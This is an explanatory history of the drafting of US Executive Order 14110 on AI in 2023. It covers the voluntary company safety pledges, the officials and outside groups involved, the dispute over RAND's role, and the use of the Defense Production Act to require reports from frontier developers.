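# How US Executive Order 14110 on AI was drafted, summer to October 30, 2023

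## Why did the White House move from company pledges to an executive order?

Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial ...", was the Biden administration's main act of AI policy. President Joe Biden signed it on October 30, 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. It required the US companies that train the largest AI models to report to the government, and it gave federal agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines. Three months before the signing, the White House had announced that seven AI companies had agreed to safety pledges, called the voluntary commitments, which had no legal force. The order built on those pledges, though the White House was already working on it when the companies made them.

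An executive order is a written directive from the president to federal agencies. The president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and a successor can cancel it the same way. An order cannot appropriate money, and it can bind private companies only where an existing statute allows it. Order 14110 includes some of these limits in its text. Agencies were to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", and its definition of "agency" left out independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, so the order could only "encourage" them to act. On the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast, the host asked Ben Buchanan, the White House special advisor on AI, whether the government could make companies disclose the material they train on. Buchanan answered that it had no authority to force public disclosure, and that what it may compel "is ultimately a congressional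 question".

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) has thirteen sections. Its best-known provision, the reporting rule in section 4.2, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industry and national defense, to make developers of the largest models disclose safety and security information. Most of the rest assigned work to agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, had 270 days to write guidelines for developing and testing AI safely. The attorney general had to report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing, and the housing secretary had to issue guidance on tenant screening. The labor secretary had to publish principles for employers on job losses, working conditions and the data they collect about staff. The president's budget office was to require each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and follow minimum safeguards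 wherever the government's own AI affects people's rights or safety. Other parts dealt with visas, patents, competition and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. The deadlines ranged from 30 to 540 days.

### From ChatGPT to the September round

In October 2022, the administration published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of principles that dealt with harms such as unfair credit algorithms. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month and the stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023. Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, credited ChatGPT with setting off the whole effort, which slightly overstates its role, since the blueprint came first. Levy wrote that in March 2023 Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, carried a laptop into the Oval Office to show Biden where the technology was going.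 That spring, the White House also turned to frontier developers, the companies training the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the heads of four AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. President Biden stopped by the meeting. The White House's readout (2023) listed three subjects of discussion: openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate and verify their safety, and their protection from attack. The July pledges covered all three. Harris said after the meeting that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products. WilmerHale's *White House Announces Initiatives to Promote “Responsible” AI Innovation* (2023) treats the remark as part of a new openness to regulation.

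The readout records one promise from the executives, to keep engaging with the administration. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed that POLITICO Magazine published on November 2, 2023, gives the better-known account, in which officials told the companies to come back in a month with ideas for the rules that should govern their industry. The two accounts are compatible, but the readout doesn't mention the one-month deadline, which comes from reporting published half a year later.

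Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document setting out what they might agree to. Buchanan described the same sequence in the 2024 interview, saying that the White House called the executives in to discuss the need for commitments and worked with them on the content, and that the companies returned in July. So the companies helped write the terms they would promise to meet. Neither account covers who proposed which pledge or what the companies refused.

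Biden announced the pledges on July 21 alongside the leaders of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House transcript, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he called the commitments "real" and "concrete", but said that managing the risk would take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight" and promised further executive action in the weeks ahead. In a statement that day, quoted in VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* (2023), the White House said it was "currently developing an executive order", so work on the order had begun before the pledges could have failed.

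Eight more companies (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) signed on September 12, bringing the total to fifteen. The White House called the pledges "an important bridge to government action" in its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The administration was drafting the order by then, according to Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023).

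### What the companies promised

The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments.

1. The companies would red-team their models, which means testing them by deliberately trying to make them behave dangerously. They would do this for every major public release, with independent experts as well as their own staff. The tests were to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, to hacking, to the use of tools and control of physical systems, to a model's capacity to copy itself, and to bias and discrimination.
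2. They would set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. It could also carry information about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get around safeguards.
3. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever has the weights can run the model. Only staff whose jobs required access would get it, and each company would run a program to detect insider threats.
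4. They would reward outsiders for reporting flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. They would develop watermarks or provenance data for AI-generated audio and images, along with tools for checking whether a given item came from their system. AI-generated text was not part of this pledge, and the marks did not have to identify the user.
6. They would publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, its limitations and its effects on fairness and bias. They could hold back findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose.
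7. They would give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy.
8. They would support AI work on problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats.

An outsider could check some of these pledges, such as whether a company has published a model report. The last two are much vaguer. Under the seventh, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to see what would break that pledge.

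The scope clause mattered more than any single commitment. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Every model on the market that day therefore fell outside the promise to red-team. The text also gave no way to measure "overall more powerful". The order's drafters later used a threshold of training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

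For the second round of pledges, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) changed which models were covered to those more powerful than the signing company's own best model. This was probably because several of the new signers, such as Adobe and Salesforce, might never have trained anything beyond GPT-4, in which case the July wording would have required little of them. The September text is also a bit softer. Companies had to examine the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model’s capabilities and use case", and their red-teaming and information sharing now had to be consistent with privacy law and their contracts.

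Both versions were meant as stopgaps. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force.

### The critics, and the trouble with waiting for Congress

On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press noted in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree...* (2023), which Fortune carried, that some of the pledges called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. James Steyer, who ran the children's media group Common Sense Media, told the agency that history gave little reason to expect tech companies to "walk the walk on a voluntary pledge". Steyer had a connection to the White House through Reed, who had been an adviser to Common Sense Media. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was more positive. In the center's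 *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), he called the pledges a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. Some also worried that the kind of regulation under discussion would favor OpenAI, Google and Microsoft over smaller rivals that could not afford to comply.

Some critics called the pledges toothless, according to the POLITICO profile, and officials replied that they were what was possible in a month. This defense is only partly convincing. Eleven weeks passed between the May meeting and the announcement, so the month can at most describe the time the companies had to bring proposals. More time would not have made the pledges enforceable either, because without a statute the White House could not have made companies hire outside testers or publish reports on their models. The White House acknowledged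 this limit in the July document, where it described the pledges as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

Some evidence suggests that the pledges changed companies' behavior, or at least that companies kept part of them. Buchanan, who had an obvious interest in the pledges looking good, said in June 2024 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had published lengthy accounts of their testing with each major release. He added that companies did not send these reports to the White House first, so it was up to whoever read them to hold companies to their pledges.

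Binding rules would usually have come from a law, but few people expected one soon. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had said he would introduce AI legislation, but in July he was still holding briefings to educate senators on AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) warned that binding requirements of any kind would take time. Josh Boak and Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press wrote in Fortune that Congress was "still in the early stages of debating AI safeguards" when Biden signed the order in October.

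The White House had also recently seen a privacy bill fail in Congress. In the summer of 2022 Congress came close to passing the first comprehensive federal privacy law. Republicans insisted that it override California's privacy law so that businesses would have one set of rules. California Democrats, including then-Speaker Nancy Pelosi, did not want to give up their law for a federal one that might be weaker. The White House needed congressional leaders for other priorities and chose not to press them on the bill, which was dead by the end of the year. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order* treats this as the moment when tech policy moved from Congress to the White House, which had limited powers but could use them without Congress. This is the profile's interpretation. No official in it says quite the same thing, though Tim Wu, who had worked on competition policy in the White House,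 called Congress "the world’s greatest football-snatcher-awayer".

Officials' on-the-record comments concerned speed. Chief of staff Jeff Zients recalled Biden telling staff, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Biden believed the government had acted too late on social media, and he cited that example on July 21 when he again asked Congress to limit the collection of personal data. An executive order was the only binding measure the White House could complete by itself in a few months.

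### What became of the pledges in the order

The reporting rule turned parts of two pledges into legal duties. It covered dual-use foundation models, the order's term for broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security, public health or safety. Their developers had to give the government the results of their red-team tests. Until NIST wrote its testing guidance, that meant any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This list closely follows the one in the July pledge but omits bias and discrimination. Developers also had to report who owned and held the model weights and how they were protecting them.

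In the July pledge, companies agreed to bring in independent testers and restrict access to their model weights. The order required them only to tell the government what they had done in both areas. Buchanan acknowledged this limit in 2024, saying that officials had discussed whether they needed new authorities to require more secure AI systems and that "we don’t have those authorities right now".

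The order gave the work on labeling AI-generated content to federal agencies and did not require companies to watermark anything. The commerce secretary had 240 days to report on methods for watermarking and detecting such content, and then had to write guidance on them. The budget office would follow with guidance on labeling the government's own content. The two loosest pledges also roughly match agency tasks in the order's civil rights sections and its programs for AI in health care and climate work.

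The order did not require companies to pay bounties for flaws, share safety information with one another, or publish reports on their models. The reporting rule required them to give test results to the government but not to the public. The companies' own pledges remained the only commitments on these points, so the pledges were broader than the order, though much weaker.

The drafters also used the pledges as a model for other countries. Section 11 directed the secretary of state to encourage allies to support "voluntary commitments similar to those that United States companies have made". The White House had consulted twenty countries while developing the pledges, and in July it had promised to work toward an international code of conduct. On October 30, the day of the signing, the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, welcomed a completed voluntary code for developers of advanced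 AI in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G-7) Nations Leaders* (2023).

By the American account, the G7 code of conduct was built on the July pledges. *U.S. Leads Global Efforts in AI Governance and Trust*, which appears to be a US government article, describes the United States as having "internationalized and expanded on" them through the G7. Inflection AI, one of the seven original signers, likewise wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code builds on existing commitments like those made at the White House. In the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*, by contrast, the code derives from principles that the EU and the other G7 members developed together, with the help of a stakeholder survey. Both accounts can be true, since Washington could bring its eight pledges to a negotiation in which others also drafted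 the text.

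## Who wrote the order, and whom did they consult?

Public accounts of the drafting name the officials in charge much more often than the people who wrote the text. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff whose office had worked out the pledges with the companies, also led the work on the order, together with a small group of White House officials. Federal departments sent in recommendations. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit that runs four research centers for the federal government, is the only outside organization that reporters have linked to draft language. How much RAND wrote is still in dispute.

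### Inside the White House

Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had put Reed in charge of AI strategy, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. Reed was a longtime Democratic policy staffer, not a technologist. He had helped write California's 2018 privacy law, and a state senator remembered finding him still going over the bill's wording at three or four in the morning. In the spring of 2023, he hosted three people from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit he had helped set up. They warned him that new AI tools would soon exploit software flaws instantly and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed said the meeting made him more certain of the danger.

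By the time of the signing, Reed was chairing an AI-only meeting scheduled three times a week in the White House's Roosevelt Room. The regular attendees were Lael Brainard, director of the National Economic Council; Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; Shuwanza Goff, who ran the Office of Legislative Affairs; and Arati Prabhakar of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also took part.

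The administration's security and economic officials had different worries. Security officials focused on Chinese and Russian interest in military AI, and on the chance that such capabilities would spread to smaller states and terrorists. Economic officials feared that other countries would follow the American example with their own rules and stifle American companies. The profile does not link these differences to particular provisions, so it is hard to know which side prevailed on what. Reed didn't want to choose between risks. He said the White House worried about homemade bioweapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do". Semafor's *Biden to sign sweeping artificial intelligence order* reports that a senior official took the same position with reporters before the signing, comparing AI policy to a decathlon in which "we don't have the luxury of picking".

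Ben Buchanan, the special advisor on AI, worked in the chief of staff's office. He came from the National Security Council (NSC), where he had been director for technology and national security, and before that he was a professor at Georgetown University. In a December 2024 interview, transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the host relayed a complaint that the order and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights read as if they came from a different administration than the 2024 national security memorandum on AI. Buchanan answered, "It was written by the same people". He didn't name those people, and the remark was imprecise, because he then credited the Blueprint to Alondra Nelson and her team at OSTP. His answer still suggests that a stable group of White House staff worked on the order and the memorandum, and that he counted himself among them.

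OSTP's contribution is easier to trace. Nelson, who led the office in 2022 and reported to Reed, oversaw the 73-page Blueprint, which took months to get through White House approval. Buchanan described the order as taking much of the Blueprint's vision and making it more concrete, with a narrower scope. The order's text supports his description. In section 10, on the government's own use of AI, the drafters listed minimum safeguards and named the Blueprint as one of their two sources. The safeguards include consulting the public, checking for discrimination, telling people when an agency uses AI on them, and letting them appeal to a human.

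Prabhakar took over OSTP after the Blueprint was finished. In 2023 the office asked the public for comments on national AI priorities, and the president's council of science advisers devoted two meetings to AI. Of all the officials, Prabhakar spoke most openly about the order while it was unfinished. At the DEF CON hacker convention in August, she told CyberScoop that the work was "not just the normal process accelerated" but "a completely different process" (*White House is fast-tracking executive order on artificial intelligence*). She praised the agencies for "stepping up" but did not explain what was different. When an Associated Press interviewer asked that month whether the order would contain enforceable measures, she replied that many measures were under consideration and that she had no timeline beyond "fast" (Fortune, *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I.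 risks will be*, 2023).

Biden demanded speed, and Zients passed the demand on. Buchanan said in the 2024 interview that when Zients cares about something, "the government does move much faster". None of these accounts describes Zients, Reed or Prabhakar writing particular passages. They led and coordinated the work, and staff whom the press never named probably did the drafting.

### Departments and advocates

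The cabinet discussed AI at two meetings. At the first, in the summer, members tried out ChatGPT, and one asked it to make a bioweapon, which it did not do. Biden gave the departments questions to study, from how to classify the power of new models to how patent law should treat what AI invents. In early October he told the cabinet it was "not hyperbole" that AI would affect every department's work.

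In an ABC News report, *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, Landers and Barr (2023) describe what seems to be the same October meeting. Biden urged the cabinet to work together on policy recommendations, and the Commerce and Homeland Security departments took the lead on those concerning national security. If departments were still working on recommendations in early October, they had about three weeks to get them into the draft that leaked later that month, so much of the text must already have existed.

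One disagreement within the government was over police use of AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Blueprint, told the Associated Press that law enforcement's use of AI, including at the border, was among the biggest challenges. The Blueprint had already treated law enforcement more leniently, which alarmed advocates. The order directed the attorney general to write a report on AI in criminal justice.

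Companies' role in the pledges is well documented, but there is much less evidence of their role in the order. Biden questioned tech executives at several gatherings, but none of the accounts used here describes a company commenting on draft text. Some details of the draft got out in the fall, when Politico's *Biden to push for government standards on AI* cited people with knowledge of the deliberations who expected rules for cloud providers and a classified annex on national security. The published order dealt with national security largely by commissioning the separate memorandum. California officials told Politico that they had worked closely with the White House on Governor Gavin Newsom's AI order, signed in September.

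Civil rights, labor and consumer groups made their case in meetings and in public. On June 20, 2023, Biden met civil society advocates at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco, with Prabhakar and Newsom present. According to Fortune, he told them, "This is important. Take as long as you need." The American Civil Liberties Union also met with the White House, and labor groups called for attention to the harm AI was already doing.

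Their written demands make it possible to compare what they asked for with what they got. Miller (2023), in *Advocates Call for White House Action on AI Harms*, collected several from the second week of August:

- The Algorithmic Justice League, the Data & Society Research Institute, the privacy group EPIC and two others wanted anti-discrimination testing in the order. They also wanted companies to carry more of the burden of finding bias, and a dedicated office for AI in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division.
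- The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, wrote to OSTP asking the administration to turn the Blueprint into binding rules, draw up a national jobs plan and issue the order by the end of the year.
- Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and EPIC published a framework that called for bright-line rules instead of self-regulation, with companies having to prove that their systems do no harm.

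Later, a coalition of congressional Democrats also asked Biden to write the Blueprint's principles into the order.

The groups gained the most on the government's own use of AI, where the order made part of the Blueprint binding on agencies. The order did not require private companies to test their products for discrimination. It directed the Civil Rights Division to convene a meeting of federal civil rights offices but did not give it a new office. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology had spent the summer trying to keep algorithmic bias on the White House's agenda. After the signing, she said her organization was "thrilled" with the attention to current harms.

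### Barack Obama's part

Biden also asked former President Barack Obama for help. According to NBC News' *Biden quietly tapped Obama to help shape his AI strategy*, the two spoke by phone in June 2023 and continued the conversation over lunch at the White House. ABC's account mentions only the lunch, which it places in June. Over the next months Obama advised Zients, Reed and Sullivan, sometimes over Zoom. Aides counted about a dozen contacts between Biden's and Obama's teams, including some while the administration was finalizing the text. Obama also talked to advocates, academics and industry leaders, and urged the industry leaders to think about bias and false information as well as national security.

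Aides said Obama was particularly helpful in preparing the ground for the companies' pledges, and Zients called his advice "critical". The ABC report says Obama also helped to "draft" the policy, but the activities it describes are meetings and advice. Nearly all of its account comes from aides to the two presidents, who had reason to be generous with credit. Obama was a well-connected adviser, but there is no evidence that he wrote any of the order.

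### The last week

Reporters obtained a draft dated October 23, a week before the signing. Bloomberg Law's *Biden AI Order Empowers Agencies to Hit Wide-Ranging Risks* (2023) put it at 111 pages. On October 27, Axios' *Draft AI executive order features civil rights, immigration* (2023) highlighted four provisions: guidance for federal contractors on AI in hiring, guidance on tenant screening, easier immigration for AI experts, and a computing-power test for models that could help with cyberattacks. All four are in the signed order in some form.

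On Thursday, October 26, Biden met with his aides in the Oval Office to review and finalize the order. The meeting was scheduled for 30 minutes but lasted 70, in a week when he was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine, the Israel-Hamas war and the choice of a new House speaker. An official told ABC that Biden had been involved at every turn. The order's main structure was already in place by then, however, so any influence he had on it must have come earlier. He signed the order the following Monday.

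### The dispute over RAND

In mid-December 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND had played a key role in the order. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarized the findings in a letter of September 13, 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, a senior RAND information scientist and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting rule and the provisions on synthetic DNA. The scientist was Jeff Alstott, who had worked at both OSTP and the NSC before joining RAND.

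RAND described its part more modestly. By Cruz's account, a spokesperson told Politico that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI* quoted another RAND statement that its researchers provided "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it. Neither statement rules out that RAND drafted text, since recommendations for an executive order can easily take that form. The two sides disagree mostly about how much RAND wrote and how much of it ended up in the order.

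Accounts of the role of Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive and a former White House official, conflict more sharply. Citing Politico, Cruz wrote to Matheny that days before the signing "you openly admitted" that RAND had helped draft the order. RAND's spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting it. Both could be true if Matheny was describing his staff's work and not his own.

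Critics cared more about who was funding RAND than about the help itself. Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is a major funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and gives great weight to such risks. The foundation gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023, to spend at Matheny's discretion, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* lists another $5.5 million, also at his discretion, which he put toward a technology policy training program and a research fund. The two gifts add up to the $16 million in Cruz's letter. The larger one arrived in the month the order was signed, so it probably paid for little of RAND's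 work on the drafts.

Bordelon obtained audio of a meeting at which RAND employees voiced concern about the organization's work on AI. He told Schreckinger (2023), in an interview for *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that it was not unusual for former officials to advise their old colleagues from a think tank. He thought the problem was that Open Philanthropy's money led think tanks to repeat one another about existential risk and made people with doubts reluctant to speak. RAND says the funding does not influence its recommendations. Bordelon's argument is about which subjects get studied, and it could hold even if no donor ever asked for a particular sentence. It is also hard to test on a single document, and most of the order deals with matters such as civil rights, jobs and immigration.

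### Did the order "capture all six" of Alstott's recommendations?

Cruz cited RAND's role as part of a broader accusation that the administration was using AI policy to censor speech. He incorrectly wrote that the order let officials monitor every company developing an AI model, but the reporting rule applied only to developers of the largest models. He also claimed that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations Alstott had given a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023. Readers can check this claim against *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), which contains the recommendations.

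| What Alstott recommended | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters must report them, secure them, and verify who is running very large computations on them. | Owners had to report clusters. The order set no security standard for them. The Commerce Department was to propose rules making cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models. |
| Developers of frontier models must maintain security during and after training, so that nobody can steal or leak a model. | Developers had to report what protections they used. The order did not require any particular protection. |
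| Frontier models must go through an independent national security assessment, and unsafe ones could be held back. | Developers had to report the results of their red-team tests. No outside assessor had to approve a model, and the government gained no power to hold one back. |
| Companies and government should have a safe harbor for sharing safety problems. | There was no general safe harbor. The health department was to set up a program to receive reports of unsafe uses of AI in health care. |
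| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that make it, must verify their customers. | OSTP was to write a screening framework that included checks on customers. Following it was voluntary for sellers, but federally funded researchers would have to buy from those that did. |
| Sellers must screen genetic material above a set length, for example 50 base pairs, for its potential to cause disease. | The same framework covered the screening of sequences, with the same reliance on federal funding. The order set no minimum length. |

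Cruz's claim is therefore wrong as he stated it. Five of Alstott's six recommendations have a counterpart in the order, but only the requirement to report computing clusters was adopted nearly intact. The difference is large for frontier models. Alstott wanted the government to be able to stop a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can stop a rocket launch, while the order required companies to report on their own tests. Cruz's footnote cites the testimony and the entire order without matching any recommendation to a provision.

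The resemblance is still too close to be a coincidence. Both texts deal with computing clusters, frontier models and gene synthesis, and both use the same figure for training compute. But we can't infer from this who borrowed from whom. By the time Alstott testified, about five weeks before the date on the leaked draft, the White House had been working for months. He may have been telling senators what RAND had already sent the White House, or repeating ideas that were common among the fairly small group of people working on AI and national security.

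Documents published in April 2026 added to the suspicion but did not settle the question. Through a freedom of information request, the Washington Examiner obtained records of how Buchanan came to the White House, which it reported in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny, who served there from March 2021 to June 2022, hired him from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded. Matheny used a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Open Philanthropy had given the center $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

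Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethical requirement and had taken direction only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The records confirm that Buchanan and Matheny had worked together, which may help explain why the White House listened to RAND in 2023, but they do not concern the drafting of the order. Matheny had left the government sixteen months before Biden signed it, and the Examiner connects Buchanan most closely with a different policy, the restriction on chip exports to China.

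## Why was the Defense Production Act used to make developers report?

The White House wanted to require frontier developers to report on their models, but an executive order could do that only with a statute behind it. In the leading case on this limit, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authorization from Congress. For the reporting rule, the drafters turned to the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Truman had signed in 1950 during the same war.

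### The power to ask questions

The DPA began with seven titles, and three are still in force. Title I lets the president make a company fill a defense order ahead of its other customers' orders. It also lets the president allocate scarce materials, a power barely used since the 1950s. The Defense Department alone uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year, according to *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Title III provides loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to expand production. Title VII contains other powers, including the government's power to collect information under section 705.

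Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the president obtain reports and records from "any person", "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", if he judges the information necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the act. In 2003 Congress added that he can use this power for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry, and they can't use the power if a federal agency already has adequate data. Anyone who willfully refuses to comply risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. A company can ask for its answers to stay confidential, and they do unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. Section 705 does not require an emergency or give the government any say over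 what a company makes.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had long used this power, section 705 of the DPA, to survey industries, usually with an electronic questionnaire. Baker lists studies of rare earth elements, underwater acoustics and satellite imagery, and one of American AI in 1994. When the bureau asked for public comments on its survey regulation in 2015, it received two. But President George H. W. Bush, signing a renewal of the DPA in 1992, warned that in peacetime section 705 "would intrude inappropriately" in the lives of people who own and work in businesses.

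Baker suggested using section 705 to follow AI research and forecast breakthroughs. He expected "challenge and controversy" if the government used it on commercial AI companies outside the defense industry. The center where Matheny and Buchanan had worked published his brief two and a half years before the order, so the drafters may well have known of it. But they didn't necessarily get the idea from it, because Commerce was already running surveys under section 705.

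### What section 4.2 required

The order gave the commerce secretary 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to require the reports. The requirement applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, so a company could have to report before it had trained anything. The definition covered models that could help non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, could automate powerful cyberattacks, or could evade human control through deception. A model still counted if the version customers used had safeguards. In practice, who had to report depended on a training compute threshold until Commerce set its own criteria.

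Developers had to keep the government informed about the training they were doing or planning, how they protected it from sophisticated attackers, who held their model weights, their red-team results, and what they had done to improve those results.

Individuals, companies and any other organizations that acquired, built or held a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

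The order did not require companies to run any tests, and until NIST issued its guidance, a company that had done no red-teaming had no results to report. Section 4.2 also did not tie the reports to a model's release, so a company could report alarming results and release the model anyway. Officials described stricter requirements. At the signing, according to the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), Biden said he would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used". Buchanan told the Washington AI Network podcast that the order held companies accountable "to make sure they're actually doing the safety tests", and that they had to hand over the information before release.

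Some of the order's wording seems chosen to fit the DPA. The drafters gave the rule's purpose as ensuring "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". That phrase is odd for a rule about dangerous models, but it fits the DPA, which exists to keep supplies available for defense. The drafters also mentioned the protection of critical infrastructure, which Congress had added to the act's definition of national defense after the September 11 attacks. The order cites the act as a whole without mentioning section 705, which Commerce later named in its own rule.

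### Why not another route?

Officials said more about why they wanted a binding rule than about why they chose this statute. Connecticut Public's *Biden plans to step up government oversight of AI with new 'pressure tests'* (2023) quotes Zients as saying that companies "can't grade their own homework". Buchanan said in June 2024 that the White House was using its executive authorities "to the fullest". Neither he nor Bruce Reed seems to have publicly compared the options, and no legal memo from the drafting has become public. The reason for the choice therefore has to be inferred from the options, each of which had a fairly obvious defect.

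The government could have quickly obtained more voluntary pledges, since fifteen companies had already signed some. But a company could decline to sign or quietly stop reporting, and a new competitor would not have made any pledge.

A new law would have been the strongest option, because Congress could have required independent tests or let an agency block a release, but it would also have been the slowest. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) reports that members of Congress had introduced more than 120 AI bills by January 2025. The few that became law were mostly parts of larger packages, and they promoted research instead of restricting companies.

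Biden could have used federal purchasing, for example by telling agencies to buy AI only from developers that reported. This would have put pressure on Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which sell a lot to the government, but a developer with no federal contracts could have ignored it. There was also a legal difficulty. Mehra points to *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court looked for a clear "nexus" between a presidential order on contractors and the aims of the Procurement Act, which governs federal purchasing. It is hard to see how tests for bioweapons risk would make that purchasing more efficient.

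The drafters used the president's emergency economic powers in the same section of the order, but only for the planned rules on foreigners who trained large models with American cloud providers. The rules were to cover models that could help with cyberattacks, and to require foreign resellers of American cloud services to check their customers' identities. The legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, together with a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015. That act deals with foreign threats and with transactions in which foreigners have an interest, so it would not have covered an American company training its own model in its own American data center.

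Section 705 covered AI developers whether or not they had federal contracts or foreign customers. It was also a fast way to get reports. The order directed Commerce to propose regulations for cloud providers, which meant a round of public comment before anyone had to comply. For developers, it directed Commerce to require reports within 90 days, which the department could do with a questionnaire. This speed was probably a large part of the appeal, given how much Biden and Zients cared about it. However, section 705 only allowed the government to collect information.

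### Was the law stretched too far?

Industry advocates opposed the requirement, and Republicans in Congress took up the complaint. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) that "there's not a national emergency" on AI. In a U.S. House hearing record, a lawmaker objected that Congress had "wisely" not authorized separate regulation of AI and that the order imposed it anyway. The National Taxpayers Union, which advocates for lower taxes, argued in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* that overusing the DPA would endanger its legitimate use in real crises.

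Biden's remarks at the signing had invited Rounds's objection. He said the government used the DPA "in the most urgent of moments" and compared the order to wartime mobilization and the race for COVID vaccines. But the objection is legally weak, because the DPA also covers defense needs in peacetime. Commerce had surveyed the underwater acoustics industry under it without an emergency.

In a more careful argument, Mehra's brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, accepts that section 705 is broad but points out that the information must serve the DPA's purposes. The act defines national defense to include military and energy production, homeland security and critical infrastructure. Presidents have mostly used the act to get tangible things such as minerals, vaccines and ventilators. AI was not in short supply, and Mehra considers many of the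 dangers in the order speculative. She adds that a court might have applied the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for steps of great economic or political significance.

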